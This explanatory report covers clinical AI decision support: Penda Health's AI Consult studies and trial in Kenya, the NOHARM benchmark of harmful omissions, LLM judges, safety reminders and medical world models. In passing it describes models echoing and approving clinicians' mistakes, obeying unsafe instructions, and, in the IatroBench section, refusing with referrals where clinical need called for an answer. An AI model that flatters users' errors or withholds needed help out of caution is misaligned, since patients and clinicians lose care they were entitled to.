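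Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history because early versions raised more red alerts than officers could reasonably act on.

### Checking a plan instead of proposing one

In Penda's first version, introduced in February 2024, officers pressed a button to request a full consultation or a management plan. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the full consultation. The model's response contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8 percent). Officers adopted 58 percent of the harmful recommendations at least partly but only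 22 percent of the beneficial ones. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

Part of the gap between 58 and 22 percent may come from how the reviewers counted. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer counts as adopting that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting beneficial advice usually requires a change.

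The current version of AI Consult doesn't propose a plan at the start, so the officer has to form a view first. The experiments on automation bias suggest this is safer than giving the officer a plan to copy. The current version also runs at every visit, whereas officers used the earlier version's button in only 47 percent of consultations.

However, a false red alert can lead an officer to abandon a correct plan, and a green check mark can reassure an officer whose plan is wrong. The model is also given the officer's reasoning, which may lead it to approve the officer's mistakes. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was especially prone to repeating clinicians' mistakes.

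### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so Penda could count alerts in both groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI reports 20,859 visits in the group with the tool and the paper reports 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The difference does not affect the findings on errors, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

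A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from that sample without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table gives the results for the main period, which began on 1 March.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
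|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

Based on the treatment figures, the raters found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it, so most treatment errors still occurred when clinicians had the tool.

Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference harder to detect, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

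A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes, so they could not tell an officer who asked about allergies but did not write down the answer from one who never asked. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490, and errors in the history fell the most. Some of the improvement is therefore probably better record-keeping. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5 percent. They acknowledge that clinicians who had an LLM checking their notes all day may have learned to write notes that LLMs rate highly.

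The ratings also show that a green check mark is weak evidence that there was no error. For each part of the visit, the next table gives the share of visits with an error, by the last color the tool gave.

| Last signal | Errors in tests | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

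The colors correlate with the physicians' judgment of diagnosis and treatment, but a third of the treatment plans with a green signal contained an error. The colors gave the officer essentially no information about whether the choice of tests was right.

### What active rollout changed

At first, many officers ignored the red alerts. Between 35 and 40 percent of visits ended with at least one unresolved red alert, and the rate was about the same in the group that could not see the alerts. In March, Penda began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and managers told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed near 40 percent among those without it.

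The reduction in treatment errors followed a similar pattern. It was 4.3 percent in February, which could be chance (95% interval −3.0 to 11.1), and 12.7 percent in the main period. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda also spent February fixing slow and unreliable alerts.

Ranking staff by unresolved alerts gives the same mark to an officer who overrules a mistaken red alert and one who ignores a correct one. One officer complained that the tool kept flagging injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If managers reward officers for turning red alerts green, some will give in to alerts like these. Ranking would be fairer if a reviewer first decided whether each alert was right.

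Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check of any part fell from 45 to 35 percent, with no similar fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the officers were learning from the tool, but the study cannot distinguish learning medicine from learning what to type to avoid red alerts. The extra checking also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

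### Twelve patient safety reports

Any employee at Penda can file a report when a patient may have come to harm. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven about patients whose officers had the tool and five about the others. Penda's reviewers sorted them by what the tool had done:

- In three cases without the tool, hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died.
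- In three cases with the tool, officers did not see or did not act on alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.
- In three other cases with the tool, the model failed to suggest a safer course. They involved a child whom an officer wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection that the officer missed.
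- In the last three cases, one with the tool and two without, the record held too little information for the tool to help.

Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of these cases. That is accurate, but it covers only harm from bad advice, not harm from missing advice. In three of the seven reports from the group with the tool, the tool failed to provide a safeguard the patient needed. The twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits are also likely to reflect a small fraction of the mistakes, since the physician panel found treatment errors in about half the visits it rated. Staff report harm they notice, and they may never learn that a patient got worse at home or went to another clinic.

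### The randomized trial

The strongest test of the tool is a trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analyzed 9,347, after excluding those they could not reach and those who had seen more than one officer. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

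The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

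Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favors the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

### How the adjusted result can favor the tool

The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, slightly against the tool. Adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because patients there are sicker, the group with the tool will have more failures even if the tool helps.

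An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic. The trial's model also allowed for differences between officers, so that a few officers with many failures would not dominate the result.

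Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. The adjusted estimate is still better because the raw comparison mixes the tool's effect with differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The statistical model's estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so these 14 estimates are not independent evidence for the tool.

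Press accounts of the trial gave opposite impressions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the group with the tool had more failures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw failure rates, 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it.

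### A review of 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of cases, neutral in 4.0 percent, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4 percent.

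The panel judged 716 responses unjustified, but officers ignored only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of those cases the officer had followed the advice at least partly. Most of the advice was sound, so the usual fault was probably following only part of it. The panel worked from records, though, and officers may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient refusing a test.

The figures provide limited evidence for a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes. Only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to measure precisely how often clinicians catch such mistakes. The sample also included only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the model missed a problem, the kind of error that the NOHARM benchmark measures across many models.

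### Why better notes did not lead to better outcomes

Officers with the tool wrote better notes in the trial as well. In a review of 2,000 visits, they had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Several plausible reasons could explain why patients did not measurably benefit, and more than one probably applies.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 percent. This assumed that an advisory tool would prevent half of all failures, which was unrealistic. The failure rate without the tool was 2.0 percent, as they had assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. To detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent on similar assumptions, they would have needed roughly 35,000 to 40,000 patients. For hospitalization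 and death, which are even rarer, they estimate more than 100,000.

Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. NPR describes an infant with a fever and a stuffy nose whose heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened to the heart, heard a murmur and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. An earlier diagnosis like that could affect the child's health for years without changing whether the cold cleared up within 14 days.

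Officers only partly followed much of the advice, and the trial added no incentives to use the tool. In the 2025 study, the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors until Penda began coaching. The trial started in the same clinics four days after that study ended. Some officers in the comparison group had probably already used the tool and kept the habits they learned from it, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

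The choice of outcome may also have worked against the tool. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9 percent compared with 12.3 percent). Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may come back, even if the officer was right not to prescribe it.

Care may have improved less than the notes did. The trial found no clear differences in several specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Antibiotic costs did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost to run.

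*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers with less training than a doctor examined each patient, drafted a plan and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and, in 95 percent of visits, said the feedback helped them give better care.

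The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64 percent of the original plans. The share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the plans revised after the LLM's feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. Academic physicians who reviewed 59 of these patients from records alone found an error rate 15.8 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had seen them found a drop of only 3.6 points, which could also be due to chance. Laboratory tests provided no evidence that the revised plans would have detected more cases of malaria, urinary infection or anemia.

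The academic physicians may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and specialists may have a better sense of the long-term risks. The researchers had also selected the 59 patients because their ratings were unusual. Even so, both Kenyan studies measured quality by having physicians read notes, and the Nigerian results suggest that this method can overstate the improvement in care. The health workers in Nigeria followed about a third of the advice and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the parts that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

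### What "no safety signal" means

In the Kenyan trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and six died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The analysis included 31 of the events, 14 in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the data are compatible with the tool cutting the odds of a serious event by 70% or nearly doubling them.

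The abstract states that LLM assistance "was safe", which is a stronger claim than these results support, though the discussion warns that similar results in the two groups are not evidence of equal safety. The researchers did not set in advance the most extra harm they would accept, which they needed to do to show that the tool was no worse than usual care.

If nobody in a group of 4,693 patients has a particular kind of event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Penda handles around 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could cause up to about 250 serious events a year without any occurring in a trial of this size. Nothing suggests that the real number is close to that, but the trial cannot rule it out.

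Reviewers are also unlikely to attribute a death to the tool if it followed a green check mark, because the officer made the mistake and the tool only failed to flag it. Comparing death rates between the two groups could reveal that kind of harm without anyone deciding what caused each death, but it would require a far larger trial.

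## The NOHARM benchmark of harmful recommendations

Trials large enough to detect rare injuries from AI advice are expensive, so researchers also ask experts to estimate the harm each recommendation could cause. The NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark applies this method to LLMs and to clinical search tools built on them. Its results suggest that these systems endanger patients mostly by leaving out something necessary, an error that a content filter cannot block and a doctor can easily overlook. However, the ratings describe potential harm, and the benchmark's developers have not tested how well the ratings predict actual injuries.

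### How experts rated the actions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) draws its cases from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which specialists answered primary care doctors' questions from patients' records without seeing the patients. The researchers chose ten cases in each of ten specialties and altered details to protect the patients' identities. For each case, specialists picked ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the advice. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether irrelevant details change a model's answer.

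The researchers then used eight LLMs to list actions a doctor might take in each case. The models proposed 17,278 actions, good and bad, and the team merged similar ones until 4,249 remained. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings. Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which weighs an action's expected benefit against its expected harm, with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity.

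| Score | Experts' view of the action | Error the model can make | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Appropriate | Omission: leaving it out | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Inappropriate | Commission: recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If the physicians were not unanimous, the researchers lowered the error's severity rating by one level.

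LLMs grade the answers. One extracts the actions from an answer and matches them to the list, and another corrects the matches. On 1,410 actions that physicians had also graded, the LLMs' grades agreed with the physicians' grades about as well as the physicians' grades agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Scoring advice on a urinary infection

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. The doctor should order a urine test, prescribe a standard antibiotic such as nitrofurantoin and tell the patient when to come back. Advanced imaging and opioids would be inappropriate. The scores below are invented, but the weights are the benchmark's own for mild, moderate and severe errors (1, 8 and 24).

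| Action | Score from all three experts | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe nitrofurantoin for five days | 9 | Severe if omitted | 24 |
| Order a urine test | 8 | Moderate if omitted | 8 |
| Explain when to come back | 7 | Mild if omitted | 1 |
| Order a CT scan | 3 | Mild if recommended | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2 | Moderate if recommended | 8 |

Precision measures how much of what the model recommended was appropriate, and recall measures how much of what the patient needed the model recommended. Both use the weights instead of counting every action equally:

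precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model recommends the antibiotic and a CT scan but omits the urine test and the advice about coming back. Its precision is 24/25, or 96 percent, because the unnecessary scan has a small weight. Its recall is 24/33, or 73 percent, mainly because of the missing urine test. F1 is 83 percent. If the model instead recommends the urine test, the advice and the scan but omits the antibiotic, precision is 90 percent, but recall drops to 27 percent and F1 to 42 percent. A model that names the right drug at the wrong dose gets half credit.

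These scores are sensitive to small disagreements among the experts. If one of the three had rated the antibiotic an 8, its weight would have fallen from 24 to 8, and the first answer's F1 from 83 to 62 percent.

Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest at which the ranking of models stayed stable. That is a reasonable way to rank products, but the weights do not mean that a severe injury is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and they give a hospital no basis for weighing one serious injury against many minor ones.

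### How often the systems made severe errors

The main analysis covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature and guidelines before they answer. The share of cases in which an answer could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the rate for every system, including these ten:

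| System | Type | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | Clinical search tool | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask | Clinical search tool | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical search tool | 5.1% |
| Glass Health | Clinical search tool | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | General LLM | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General LLM | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General LLM | 13.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical LLM | 14.4% |
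| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General LLM | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General LLM | 24.6% |

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every model had a lower rate, although Llama 4 Maverick's was only a third lower. The comparison gives context for the models' errors, but doctors in a hospital without AI would still treat the patient and ask a specialist.

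The clinical tools probably did better because of retrieval and careful design more than medical training, since MedGemma, an LLM trained for medicine, did no better than several general models. The clinical tools also lost less accuracy on the variants with irrelevant changes. But the ranking may not hold on other tests. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues in which general models outperformed specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

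The results also give little reason to prefer one clinical tool to another. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four tools, although AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a company announcement, advertises first place and a severity-weighted F1 of 86.15 percent.

Omissions made up more than 80 percent of severe errors, partly because the grading software often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a prompt. Similarly, a doctor who asks which antibiotic to use may already have ordered a urine test. Still, an omission counted as severe only if all three experts thought that leaving out the action could cause severe harm.

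### Why a content filter misses most severe errors

Some safeguards check an AI's answer for dangerous statements before a clinician sees it. On the NOHARM cases, even a perfect filter of this kind would remove fewer than a fifth of severe errors, because the rest are omissions and leave no text to block.

Asking a second LLM whether anything is missing does not easily solve the problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of LLM judge on clinical notes with a single planted error, comparing each with an otherwise identical correct note. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even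 then the two best methods flagged only 25 and 37 percent of notes with omissions.

Checking advice is probably harder than checking notes, because no transcript lists what the patient needs and someone has to write that list in advance. The AI Clinician's developers could do this for sepsis because they covered only two treatments. Two of their four hazards were omissions. A general LLM would need a list for every condition a doctor might ask about.

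Scoring rules can also miss harmful omissions. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), one LLM used a structured review to assess answers to scenarios in which caution conflicted with clinical need. It found harmful omissions in 551 answers, but a second LLM with a different scoring guide rated 477 of them (86.6 percent) as having none. Physicians who used the second guide agreed with that LLM about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the missed omissions to the guide, which was lenient toward refusals that referred the user to other help. The scenarios were designed to provoke this conflict, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary consultations.

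A model can also score well on F1 while missing an action that is critical to the patient's safety. If a patient needs four actions that each have a severe weight, a model that recommends three of them still gets a recall of about 75 percent. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a missing safety-critical action should cap the whole score, so that other good advice cannot make up for it. The share of cases with a severe error is more useful to a hospital than F1 because a single severe error is enough to count the case.

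A second model can help if it is allowed to revise the answer as well as reject it. Wu and colleagues found that models did an average of 2.6 percentage points better when they reviewed answers from a different company's model than when they reviewed their own. The gain depended on a strong model making the final revision, and some combinations did worse than a single model.

### The study of 101 physicians

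Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI helps doctors on the same cases. They recruited 101 general physicians in the United States, mostly from internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- With conventional resources, physicians could search the internet and consult reference works but not use AI.
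- With AI assistance, they could chat with GPT-5.4.
- With any resource, they could use whatever they liked, including commercial clinical AI.

This was a crossover study, in which every participant works under every condition, so differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored all 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

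Plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The difference was larger between physicians who used AI and those who did not, but that comparison is less reliable because physicians chose whether to use it. Those who used it sent GPT-5.4 an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher.

Physicians with AI assistance still scored below many of the models working alone. One reason, based on the chat transcripts, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed.

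The score leaves out the cost of adopting every suggestion, because the experts rated only medical harm to the patient. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended were associated with 3.2 times the cost of those that physicians recommended. Some suggestions that physicians dropped may have been appropriate but not worth the money.

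### When human review removes good advice

A doctor who reviews AI advice may reject advice the patient needed along with harmful advice, so review can make care worse, although hospitals often assume it can only make care safer. The stop rate does not count rejections of needed advice, so it can look excellent even when review does more harm than good.

Suppose an AI writes plans for 100 patients. Two plans contain a dangerous recommendation and eight others leave out an essential action, so 10 patients face a severe error. The reviewing doctors remove both dangerous recommendations and add the missing action to four of the others, but they also delete an essential action from seven sound plans. The stop rate is 100 percent, yet 11 patients now face a severe error. These numbers are invented, but doctors do reject sound advice, as they did in the Imperial simulation.

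The physician study supports the conclusion that a hospital should measure what doctors delete and add as well as what they stop, but it does not show that hospitals should remove the doctor. Its participants wrote their own plans with a chatbot available, rather than approving or correcting a finished plan. They worked from a written case prepared by another doctor and could not question or examine the patient. Busy physicians may also leave routine steps unstated, which the strict grading would count as omissions.

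### Unsafe steps before a correct diagnosis

NOHARM scores one answer to one question, but a hospital patient's care involves many decisions. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) examined whole sequences of AI decisions on 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American database and 108 teaching cases.

For each case, the AI made a decision using only the evidence available on admission, then decided again as later results were released in stages. An LLM rated each decision for potential harm from 0 to 3, and clinicians rated a sample of the decisions to correct its estimates. A rating of 2 or 3 marked a decision as potentially unsafe.

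At the Chinese hospital, 55.2 percent of the sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval 42.9 to 66.9). The figure was 76.2 percent for the American admissions and 39.6 percent for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6 percent of its sequences at the Chinese hospital, but 35.2 percent of those successful sequences included a potentially unsafe decision. As in NOHARM, omissions, especially of urgent actions, were the most common failure.

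These figures are high partly because the AI made several decisions per admission, any of which could be unsafe. The Chinese admissions had almost five decision points on average, and between 23 and 29 percent of decisions were potentially unsafe, depending on the stage of the stay. The AI's choices also didn't change the record, so if it failed to order a test that the real doctors had ordered, the result still appeared at the next stage. In a real hospital, the patient might have fared worse without the test, or a nurse might have noticed it was missing.

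Chen and colleagues then tested what happens when someone objects to an error. They returned to the first mistake in a sequence and either told the AI only that its decision had been rejected or explained the problem and the correct action. Clinicians rated 150 of these episodes.

| | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

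A doctor who only clicks "reject" will therefore often see the same mistake at the next decision. An explanation works much better, but the doctor still has to check what follows. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI may keep applying a correction after new results have made it outdated. Unsupported claims made up 21 percent of the new unsafe problems after a correction and 13 percent after a bare rejection, which is consistent with this suggestion but does not prove it.

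### Short safety reminders

A hospital can also try to prevent errors by instructing the model in advance. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, on 20 open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run. Researchers gave the models 601 cases with instructions, some unsafe, and asked them to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. Some prompts included a brief reminder to verify a request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety.

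The reminders cut harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved. They are worth trying because they add only a few sentences and reduce harmful choices by about two-fifths. But a model that makes a harmful choice one time in ten still needs other safeguards. Answers also varied between runs. When researchers repeated the same test ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4 percent of groups, so a hospital that tests each case once may miss a dangerous answer.

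The experiment tested whether models obey unsafe instructions, which matters because LLMs often repeat a doctor's mistakes. But choosing from a list is easier than noticing that a necessary action is missing. A reminder may also affect products differently. In NOHARM, a prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general LLMs but worsened the clinical tools, whose makers had probably already tuned their instructions. A hospital would have to test any reminder on the product it uses.

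### Expected harm and actual injuries

Wu and colleagues caution that their rates are indicators for a selected set of cases and do not estimate how often patients come to harm. A rate of 9 percent does not mean that nine patients in 100 would be injured. The number of injuries also depends on how often clinicians correct the error and how often an uncorrected error hurts someone:

injury rate = rate of unsafe answers × share that clinicians leave uncorrected × share of those that cause injury.

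The last factor is the hardest to measure. The review of Penda's first tool in Kenya provides a rough check. Officers at least partly adopted 67 potentially harmful recommendations, and follow-up found no resulting harm. Even if follow-up was complete, zero injuries in 67 cases would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 4 percent. If the same range applied to a model that gave unsafe answers in 9 percent of cases, and doctors corrected half of those answers, the model could cause between zero and about two injuries per 1,000 consultations. That range is too wide to be much help to a hospital deciding whether a tool is safe enough.

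Experts also agree less about severity than Wu and colleagues' 95.5 percent concordance suggests, because ratings count as concordant if they fall within two points of each other. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although one expert considers the omission mild and another severe. In a stricter test by Chen and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether each of 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm, and their agreement was only 0.16, not far above chance. Those cases were harder, since all were suspected errors, but the result suggests that a different panel could produce noticeably different harm rates.

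The list of actions could be missing important ones that none of the eight LLMs proposed, because physicians compiled it by merging and checking those models' options. NOHARM would not penalize a model for omitting an action that isn't on the list. The raters mostly worked at academic medical centers, and the cases were outpatient questions that could wait for an emailed answer. The results may not apply to an emergency department or intensive care unit, where omitting the same action could cause harm within minutes.

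Within those limits, the ratings can be used to identify which systems omit more of what specialists consider necessary, and in which cases. They cannot predict how a particular patient would respond if a doctor followed the advice. Researchers have tried to predict this with simulations.

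## Models that simulate what a treatment will do to a patient

Some models simulate how a patient might fare under each treatment a doctor could choose. Several are good at forecasting illness under ordinary care. Comparing treatments is much harder, because a medical record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient got. A model can predict that outcome accurately and still be wrong about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

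### How a medical world model works

A world model predicts how a situation will change in response to an action, so software can try out actions in simulation first. Engineers use such models to plan the movements of robots and driverless cars. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medicine, where the model predicts how a patient's condition will change in response to a treatment.

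The model encodes the patient's history, such as scans, test results and earlier treatments, as a list of numbers called the state, z. From past records it learns

p(next state | state, action),

the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the treatment. To compare two drugs, the software starts from the same z and predicts the next state under each drug. It then feeds each prediction back into the model to get the state after that, and continues for as long as the doctor wants to look ahead. Researchers call each simulated future a rollout.

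The AI Clinician already contained a simple model of this kind for sepsis, a table giving the probability that a patient would move from one of 750 groups to another after a given treatment. Newer systems replace the table with a neural network, which doesn't have to treat everyone in a group alike.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, distinguish four types of model: those that only forecast, those that predict the next state under a specified treatment, those that compare treatments, and those that plan a whole course of care. They note that each successive type adds assumptions that accurate forecasts cannot confirm. The evidence is strongest for forecasting. Delphi-2M, for example, predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 British volunteers and validated it on data from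 1.9 million Danes without adjusting it.

### CLARITY and brain tumor treatment

CLARITY is one of the few systems that compare treatments. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, used data from 203 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor, who had 654 follow-up MRI scans between them. They trained the model on about three-quarters of the patients and kept the rest for validation and testing. The system works as follows:

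1. An image model encodes the scan from before treatment as z.
2. An LLM such as GPT-5 reads the patient's details and proposes several combinations of drugs and radiotherapy.
3. For each combination, the world model predicts z after treatment. It also takes into account the patient's age, sex and tumor markers, and the time until the next scan.
4. A survival model compares z before and after treatment and calculates a risk score and a one-year survival probability.
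5. The software sends the scores back to the LLM, which proposes new combinations. After three rounds, the software recommends the combination with the lowest risk score.

Ding and colleagues trained the world model to predict the encoding of each patient's next real scan, without generating the image. One simulation takes about a third of a second, compared with 20 to 39 seconds for a version that generates images, so the software can try many combinations.

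CLARITY's survival predictions had a C-index of 0.794, compared with 0.713 for the best standard survival model. The C-index is the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies sooner, so guessing would score 0.5. CLARITY's recommended treatments matched those the doctors had given with an F1 of 57.1 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for GPT-5 alone. On 298 patients from another hospital, without retraining, CLARITY's F1 was 50.2 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for GPT-5 alone.

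Neither measure tests the simulated alternatives. The C-index compares predictions with survival under the treatment each patient received. F1 measures agreement with the doctor, so the score drops when the model picks a regimen the doctor didn't choose, even if that regimen would have kept the patient alive longer.

Ding and colleagues also asked two medical experts to compare CLARITY's choice with the doctor's in 40 cases, without saying which was which. The experts considered the two equivalent, or CLARITY's no worse, in 24 cases, preferred CLARITY's in 14 and preferred the doctor's in two. This is a fairer test because it allows for good departures from past practice, but it measures how sensible a treatment looks from a case summary, which may have left out a side effect or a patient's refusal that the treating doctor knew about.

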